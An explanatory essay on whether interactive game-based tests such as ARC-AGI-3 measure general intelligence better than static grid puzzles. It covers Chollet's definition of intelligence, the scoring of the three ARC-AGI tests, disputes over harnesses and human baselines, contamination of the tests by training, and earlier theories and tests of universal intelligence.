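# Are interactive environments better tests of general intelligence than static puzzles?

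## What does ARC-AGI-3 ask of an AI that the earlier puzzles did not?

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure general intelligence in AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first one in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of grid puzzles. They are static because each puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of small games without instructions. It is interactive, meaning each action changes what the player sees next, so the player has to act to find things out.

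Researchers disagree about whether that change makes a better test of general intelligence. The foundation thinks it does, and its argument starts from a definition of intelligence that Chollet wrote well before the games existed.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Most AI tests measure skill, such as how well a program plays chess or labels photographs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a suitable move for each. For a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough samples the table can play very well, but it still has next to no ability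 to handle anything unfamiliar.

Chess skill is better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a program. No one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. It is easy to wrongly assume the same of a program.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how little experience a system needs to learn a new task, given what it already knows. In outline, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

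skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The formula's priors, experience and generalization difficulty terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A system's priors are the share of the shortest program for solving a task that its starting state already supplies. Its experience is the relevant, new information it receives while learning, measured against the same program. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the starting system and the best possible solution to the training examples. A system therefore rates highly if it can handle tests that differ greatly from its training examples with little prior knowledge and experience.

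Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real AI model. Chollet thought it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, so he held it roughly constant instead. ARC-AGI tasks require only Core Knowledge priors, which are basic notions that people have very early in life: objects persist and move as wholes, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and shapes have insides and outsides. Other knowledge, such as French, should not help a test taker.

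Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition, and not everyone accepts it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions the test more than the definition, arguing that a test built so tightly around one class of abstraction puzzle may only measure aptitude at those puzzles. This concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he had not established it for his test.

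### The grid puzzles, and why the foundation moved on

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 usually has two to five example pairs of input and output grids, and at least one new input grid to solve. In one that Chollet published, each input contains a red object and a blue object, and in the output the red object has moved toward the blue one until they touch. Other puzzles require completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the shape that appears most often. The solver has to infer the rule from the example pairs, without written instructions, and apply it to the new grid by working out the output's height, width and the colour of every cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

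ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept this format and made the rules deeper. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how:

- Several rules can apply at once. In one puzzle the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of its own shape.
- A rule can run in steps, with the place of each object depending on where the previous one went, so that nobody can predict the last position without working through the earlier ones.
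- A rule can depend on context. Shapes stack on the left or on the right according to, say, the colour of their outline.
- A puzzle can define its own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key: a shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

People could often solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles almost at a glance, whereas ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took human testers 2.7 minutes on average. The designers also wanted the new puzzles to resist brute force. Entries to a 2020 contest, which relied mostly on variations of exhaustive program search, had together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles.

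The foundation's main complaint about puzzles of this kind is that, however deep the rule, the solver is handed everything needed to find it. The puzzle's writer chooses example pairs that let a solver recover the rule. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation argues that agents outside a test rarely receive information this way and have to seek it out. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes the two puzzle tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". Chollet saw the limitation from the start. He listed all-or-nothing marking among the weaknesses of his 2019 test, and noted that people often solve real problems by forming a guess, trying it out and revising it. He suggested letting the solver request new inputs and receive feedback on each attempt, then scoring it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 departs much further from the puzzle format than he proposed, but the scoring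 idea is recognisably the same.

The foundation had two more practical reasons. The first was that the puzzles were nearing saturation, where top systems all score too high for a test to separate them. *PotARCin* (2026) gives the near-saturation of ARC-AGI-1 as the motive for both later versions. The second was that training had begun to threaten the puzzles' validity as a test. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After a few million rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost any the test might contain, so it has little left to adapt to. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not.

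Of these reasons, only the one about seeking information specifically supports interactive tests. Saturation could have justified a third, harder set of puzzles. Developers can also generate lookalike games by the million and train on them, just as they can with puzzles. The foundation acknowledges this in *ARC-AGI-3*, where it classes training on synthetic lookalike games as a form of overfitting and says it will keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. Its real defence is to keep most of the games hidden and make them different from the published ones, which a static test could also do.

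### Inside a game

The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the player has at most seven moves: four keys that roughly mean up, down, left and right, a fifth key whose effect varies (such as rotating an object or picking it up), a click on any cell, and an undo. The player can also restart. Each game allows some or all of these moves, and the player knows which. The screen doesn't change until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

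ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", which is almost literally true. The prompt for an AI model states that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and explains how to submit a move.

In ls20, one of three sample games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player moves around a map and must put a symbol through various transformations until it matches another object, then bring it to that object. A newcomer knows none of this. They see coloured shapes, press a key and look for what moved. From there they have to find out what alters the symbol and that the goal is to make it match. In another sample game, vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches the right height.

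Each game has several levels (six to ten in the public games), and players learn in the early levels what they need for the later ones. The first level is easy by design, and a player can sometimes win it by luck. Pressing keys at random wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones and take longer. In vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50.

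Games in ARC-AGI-3 may not contain letters, digits or recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and they may not rely on conventions such as green for "go". Each game must also be new. The designers treat two games as too alike if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that nobody could get past the opening level by luck.

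The foundation says that the games test four abilities:

- Exploration is getting information by acting.
- Modelling is turning what the player has seen into an account of how the game works, good enough to predict what happens next.
- Goal-setting is working out what to aim for.
- Planning and execution is finding a path to the goal and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

The grid puzzles already tested modelling, but they barely tested the other abilities, because the solver never chose what evidence to look at and always had the same task of drawing the missing grid. The term "goal-setting" overstates what the player does in ARC-AGI-3, since the designers fix the winning condition of every level and the player has to discover it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, acknowledges that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended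 goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Playing over many turns also requires memory, so a model's score can depend heavily on the software that connects it to the game, a complication the earlier puzzles mostly avoided. To test a model on a puzzle, the foundation sends it the task and reads back a grid. A game can run to hundreds of moves, each frame has 4,096 cells, and a language model by itself retains nothing from one request to the next. Software called a harness has to pass it the frames, send its moves to the game and determine what it remembers. The foundation's Standard harness is a minimal setup, the same for every company's models, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% with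 the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces, which carries some risk of leakage. It reserves the last 55 for its prize competition and lets very few people see them. Public games are therefore a small minority, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. It is unclear how the sets compare in difficulty. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls the public set harder than the semi-private one.

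### People as the yardstick

The foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco to help decide which games to keep. According to the paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level.

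This is the basis for the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim does not mean that a typical person solves all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* comes with play records for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 plays (about 42%) ended in a complete solution.

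The same sessions supply the standard for scoring. On each level the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. (Until April 2026 it took the second-best, a stricter standard.) The score is called RHAE, for Relative Human Action Efficiency, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

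level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the average over all games. An AI that beats the human baseline on a level earns a small, capped bonus, which can offset a weaker score on another level. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completes.

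Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions, and an agent finishes three of them.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | fails | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 15%. The cap for completing three levels is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%, but the agent falls well short because it was slow on levels 2 and 3. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human gets 25%, less than the 40% for an agent that plays three levels at human pace and then gets stuck. So a system that scores 25% may have slowly solved every game, rather than only a quarter of them.

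In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation lists several resources that an intelligent system might economise on, including data, time, computation and risk. It uses the number of actions as a single proxy for them all, although time or computation would be easier to connect to cost. Actions are comparable between people and machines, unlike seconds of thought or units of computation. Counting them also exposes brute force. For example, the program that won the foundation's 2025 preview contest took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. Reasoning between moves is not counted, so a model can deliberate for any length of time before acting. The leaderboard shows the cost of a run separately.

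Actions are also the closest thing in a game to what Chollet called experience, because each one gives the player a little more information about how the game works. The match is rough, because RHAE counts an action used to walk down a corridor the player already understands the same as one that leads to a discovery. The human baseline includes both kinds of action, which corrects for some of this.

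A larger gap is that RHAE counts only experience, while Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience. The designers try to control for priors by making every game new and keeping most of them secret. But if a model has practised on thousands of similar games, it will need few actions to work out the next one, and its RHAE score will make it look like a fast learner.

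## What have scores on the three ARC-AGI tests turned out to mean?

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Practice was already an issue when an AI model first did well on an ARC-AGI test. Language models had made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. By the foundation's revised estimate, each puzzle cost $26 with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024. A person would cost about $5 per puzzle.

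OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the foundation publishes those puzzles for people to learn from. But the foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from the training.

Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough". He argued that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced it, because earlier models could only fetch and apply stored patterns, while o3 could recombine stored patterns into a new program for an unfamiliar puzzle. He suggested that o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of thought, but said he was speculating. He didn't think o3 was an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even on the larger budget, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy. He also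 predicted that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95%.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the preview. According to a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low-effort setting and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Whatever o3 had learned about grid puzzles did not carry over very far, even though ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and only somewhat deeper rules.

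### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2 did not stay hard for long. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% at $77 a puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that a company called Poetiq then reached 54% at about $31 a puzzle. Poetiq used Google's existing Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% alone, in a harness that had the model improve its answers over several rounds. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle.

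The foundation also runs a yearly competition for open-source systems that work offline on a small computing budget. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) report on the 4 December results for the news site Paktechstan, the new winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

Competition scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, because entrants build their systems for these puzzles. The 2025 winners relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also describes a specialised network with only 7 million parameters, tiny for a modern AI model, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than the released o3 scored at low effort. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, much of the credit for such a score belongs to the developers.

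Commercial models are a harder case because their makers present them as general. The foundation's best evidence that they too had absorbed ARC material comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives each puzzle as rows of digits, which are arbitrarily matched to colours, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta, both of which match ARC's colour scheme.

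The model's knowledge of ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, is good evidence that it met ARC data in training. But it could have picked up the code from public puzzles, and knowing the code doesn't help anyone find a rule, so this is weak evidence about the score. Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helped but say they cannot measure by how much.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

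A model can also get a puzzle right without finding the rule the designer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

The researchers asked three reasoning models for the output grid and also for the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into intended ones, unintended ones that still fit the examples, and incorrect ones. They did the same with answers that people had given in an earlier study. In over 90% of the cases they checked, a model's grid followed from the rule it had stated, so the stated rule was a fair guide to how the model had solved the puzzle. These were the shares of correct grids at medium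 reasoning effort:

| | Puzzle as text | Puzzle as image | Image, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the numbers that appeared least often, took the second smallest of them, and got the puzzle right.

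Some of this may come from the format. People saw colours while the models saw digits, and sorting digits by size is more natural than sorting colours. When the models were given images, they often described the right rule but failed to draw the grid. So accuracy overstated what the models understood with digits and understated it with images. The models were also from 2025, and the researchers did not run them at their highest effort.

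One way to catch a lucky rule is to make the model apply it more often. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind with ten test grids each. The best of the open-weight models they tried got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63.5% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get a full ten on only about 1% of puzzles. So the models probably had some rules exactly right and an approximation of many others. (The strongest commercial models might do better. The study left them out.)

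An ARC-AGI-3 game includes a check of this sort. A player has to reuse what it learned on the first level in at least five more, so a false idea of the rules will usually show. This is an advantage over a puzzle with one or two test grids, but it doesn't depend on interactivity, since Mondorf and colleagues got much the same check by adding grids to static puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

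When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 7.8%, and ARC Prize still described the games as "hard for today's AI". GPT-6 Astra almost completed them in September. The December figures below come from Faisal, who gives no Provider Adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| 2026 | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
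|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, it found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. If so, counting actions may add little to counting completed levels when ARC Prize compares leading models, though it does expose brute-force programs.

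The notes Astra kept during play give some idea of how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the rules and plan sequences of moves. An entry such as "retract10 to2" stood for a change to one of the game's mechanisms. This looks like the modelling that the foundation wanted to test. But the foundation's analysis doesn't discuss what OpenAI trained Astra on, so practice on similar games could be part of the explanation, as practice on public puzzles could be for o3.

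### The dispute over harnesses

At launch, the foundation allowed only the barest harness for its official scores. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a general intelligence shouldn't need people to set it up for each new task, and that a clever harness would measure the intelligence of whoever wrote it. It backed this with an experiment in which hired researchers built harnesses after seeing only three public games, and then tested those harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On the game bp35, it scored 0% either way.

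The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The same numbers also show that a model scoring 0% may be able to play. The Duke harness let the model write code to search the record of its earlier moves. This is a fairly general kind of help, and the harness did not contain the solution to tr87. *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the ban on harnesses to forbidding chains of thought on ARC-AGI-1.

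In a Hacker News thread about *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet told critics that if an AGI needs a harness, it can make its own.

By July, outside teams were reporting nearly perfect scores on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way. But scores on public games are weak evidence by themselves, because developers can study the games. The foundation showed this at launch by publishing a harness that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

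A better challenge to the foundation's policy came from a much smaller change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looked into why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. It found two causes in the official harness:

- The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each time.
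- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost track of what it had done.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses both settings in its own products, and neither contains any information about the games.

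In September, ARC Prize decided to report results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. It says the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

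The Provider Adapter score seems to be better evidence of how well a model learns by acting. In the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each action, except for what it writes down, so its score depends partly on how well it takes notes. The people in the foundation's tests could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this reading. Its score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort, but with the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7%.

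The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the Provider Adapter but is 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 without it. This is a drawback of testing over many turns, but it also affects static tests to some extent. Poetiq's harness added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, which is static.

### Do people score 100%?

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure required only that two testers finish each game, while the AI figure is an RHAE score, on which a typical person would be far below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's own play records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. momom2 put the average between 40% and 80%, and called the foundation's comparison "basically p-hacking",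 meaning that it had picked its measures to get the result it wanted.

The way the foundation sets its baseline makes a low average almost inevitable. The hard levels carry the most weight, and only the strongest players get far enough to set the standard on them, while everyone who got stuck earlier scores zero.

In the thread about *ARC-AGI-3*, critics complained that the baseline came from the second-best player, as it did until April, and that the testers had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet replied that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed and that "It's not like we tested Stanford grad students". He added that at least half of the testers usually finished a game, and that even the best of them used many more actions than necessary, so most readers of the forum could beat the baseline. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline as a target, but it doesn't show how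 an ordinary person would score. Another commenter asked what score a player would get by copying a randomly chosen tester in each game, and OpenAI's 48% is the closest answer.

The average is also questionable because people may not have been trying very hard. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit. The bonus for each finished game also gave testers a reason to abandon hard games and look for easier ones. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes the same criticism of the human tests for ARC-AGI-2, where the average score was 60% and some puzzles were solved by only two of nine testers.

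So people can probably score higher than 48%, though they typically scored below 100%. The foundation was right that AI models were far behind people in March, even compared with the 48% figure. By July the gap was much smaller than the foundation's leaderboard suggested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when its reasoning was kept, which was within ten points of the average tester.

### After saturation

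The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. It notes that it said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI, much as Chollet had said of ARC-AGI-1 two years earlier. It sees each test as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people at the time. Chollet wrote in his post on o3 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

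On that view, no single score can settle the matter, and how long each new test stays hard is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for five years and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. This isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because models were improving much faster by 2026, but making the test interactive clearly did not keep it hard for long.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. At least a few ordinary people could solve each task in the first three tests. The foundation may not be able to keep to that rule when the tasks require invention.

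## Do theories of intelligence and studies of people and animals favour interactive tests?

Chollet's definition of intelligence does not require a test to be interactive, and he first applied it to static puzzles. An older definition, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), more clearly favours interaction. They compared what psychologists had written about intelligence, summarised it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition mathematically.

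### Success in every possible environment

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
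- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in it cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count the most.

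The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple rules will do well where the weights are largest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

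In the formula, a static puzzle is an environment that lasts one step. The agent sees the example grids, gives an answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0, so V is its chance of answering correctly. Nothing it does can change what it sees. In an example from Legg and Hutter, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. A puzzle could describe this choice, but the agent's answer wouldn't affect its later rewards. For this reason, Legg and Hutter criticised an earlier proposal in which an algorithm sets the test taker a series of problems, writing that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

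So interactive tests can cover everything static tests cover, and more, but this doesn't make any particular game better evidence than a particular puzzle. Each environment's weight depends only on its complexity, so a game and a puzzle with equally long programs count the same. A real test is also a tiny sample of all possible environments, whether it has 135 games or several hundred puzzles.

Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about what success means. Chollet used a lookup table as his example of skill without intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds in a very wide range of environments. By their standard, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would not be marked down for that practice, but it would also have to do well at many things other than games.

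Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K for every environment. The result also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. If a change of language makes one environment's program ten bits shorter, that environment's weight grows about a thousandfold.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices let an agent score close to the maximum with any fixed way of behaving, even doing nothing. Their proof uses an environment that runs normally while the agent keeps to that behaviour, but never gives another reward once the agent deviates. If the reference machine's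 language makes this environment's program short enough, the environment gets most of the weight in the agent's score. They call such languages unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The theory therefore supports putting interactive environments in a test, but doesn't offer a neutral way to choose them.

### When a simple program matched people

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test for people, animals and machines alike. They called it an "anytime" test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and still have a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran. They changed the original scheme in several ways:

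- Under the original weights, the 16 or so simplest environments would account for about 95% of the score. The new test adjusts its difficulty to the test taker instead.
- In many environments, nothing the agent does affects its reward. The new test admits only those where the agent can always still gain or lose something.
- A computable measure that counts running time as well as program length replaces K.

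They also identified a problem that static puzzles don't have, which is that an agent may never reach the hard part of an environment. In their example, only one long sequence of actions leads to anything complicated, so almost every agent experiences the environment as simple. The solver of a puzzle always faces the whole puzzle. (ARC-AGI-3 gets around this by making players finish each level before the next.)

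A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that did not adapt to the test taker. The player moved among three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern of moves and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player had to find out which was which and learn to follow Good. A test consisted of seven environments and 350 moves. A player moving at random would average a reward of 0.

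The researchers gave the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison somewhat favoured the algorithm, Q-learning, because the researchers had picked its settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. The sample of people was also small. But the researchers doubted that longer or harder versions would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test had failed to capture the difference between it and a person. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) says the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

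This is good evidence that interaction alone is not enough to make a good test of general intelligence. The test had a mathematical basis, used the same tasks for people and machines, and required the player to learn by acting, yet a table of numbers did as well as university staff. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the choice of environments. Random generation favours very simple patterns, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that moving from passive to interactive environments was a step in the right direction but "not the solution yet", and they wanted environments that would reward building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others.

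### Why puzzles work for people

Static tests have a much better record with people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, which resembles the ARC puzzles, the test taker completes a pattern of shapes. A short test like this can reveal a lot about abilities it doesn't measure directly, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman named the factor behind these correlations g, for general intelligence.

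Psychologists have also tried dynamic tests, in which a tester gives feedback after each problem and the person has to adapt. These measure learning more directly, and are fairer to someone who learns quickly but has had little schooling. They never became standard, partly because they take a lot of the tester's time and leave more room for the tester's bias. Legg and Hutter point out that neither drawback need apply when testing machines, since software can give the test.

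The larger problem with human tests is that the correlations may not hold for machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program from 2003 that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. A student wrote it as part of a term's work. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it mostly checked number and letter sequences for a few common patterns. It guessed on question types it had no method for.

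They also show that a task's link with g in people does not predict how machines will cope with it. These were their examples in 2012:

| Task | Link with g in people | Machines in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Relatively weak | Good |
| Completing a series | Very strong | Good |
| Reading distorted letters | Presumably very weak | Poor |

A correlation also requires a population, and it is unclear which machines would make up that population. People share a biology and a broadly similar upbringing, whereas a programmer can write a machine that fails every easy question and passes the hard ones. Even if abilities correlated across one generation of AI models, they might not in the next.

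This argument counts against games as much as puzzles. Even if people who pick up new games quickly are also good at planning a project, the same may not be true of a model. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo make another point that does favour interactive tests. Regular IQ tests leave out some important abilities that almost everyone has. Exploring seems to be one of these. Examiners don't check whether an adult would press an unfamiliar button to see what it does, but they can't take this for granted with a machine.

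Some researchers start from a theory of human abilities but test each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad groups. The battery gives equal weight to ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

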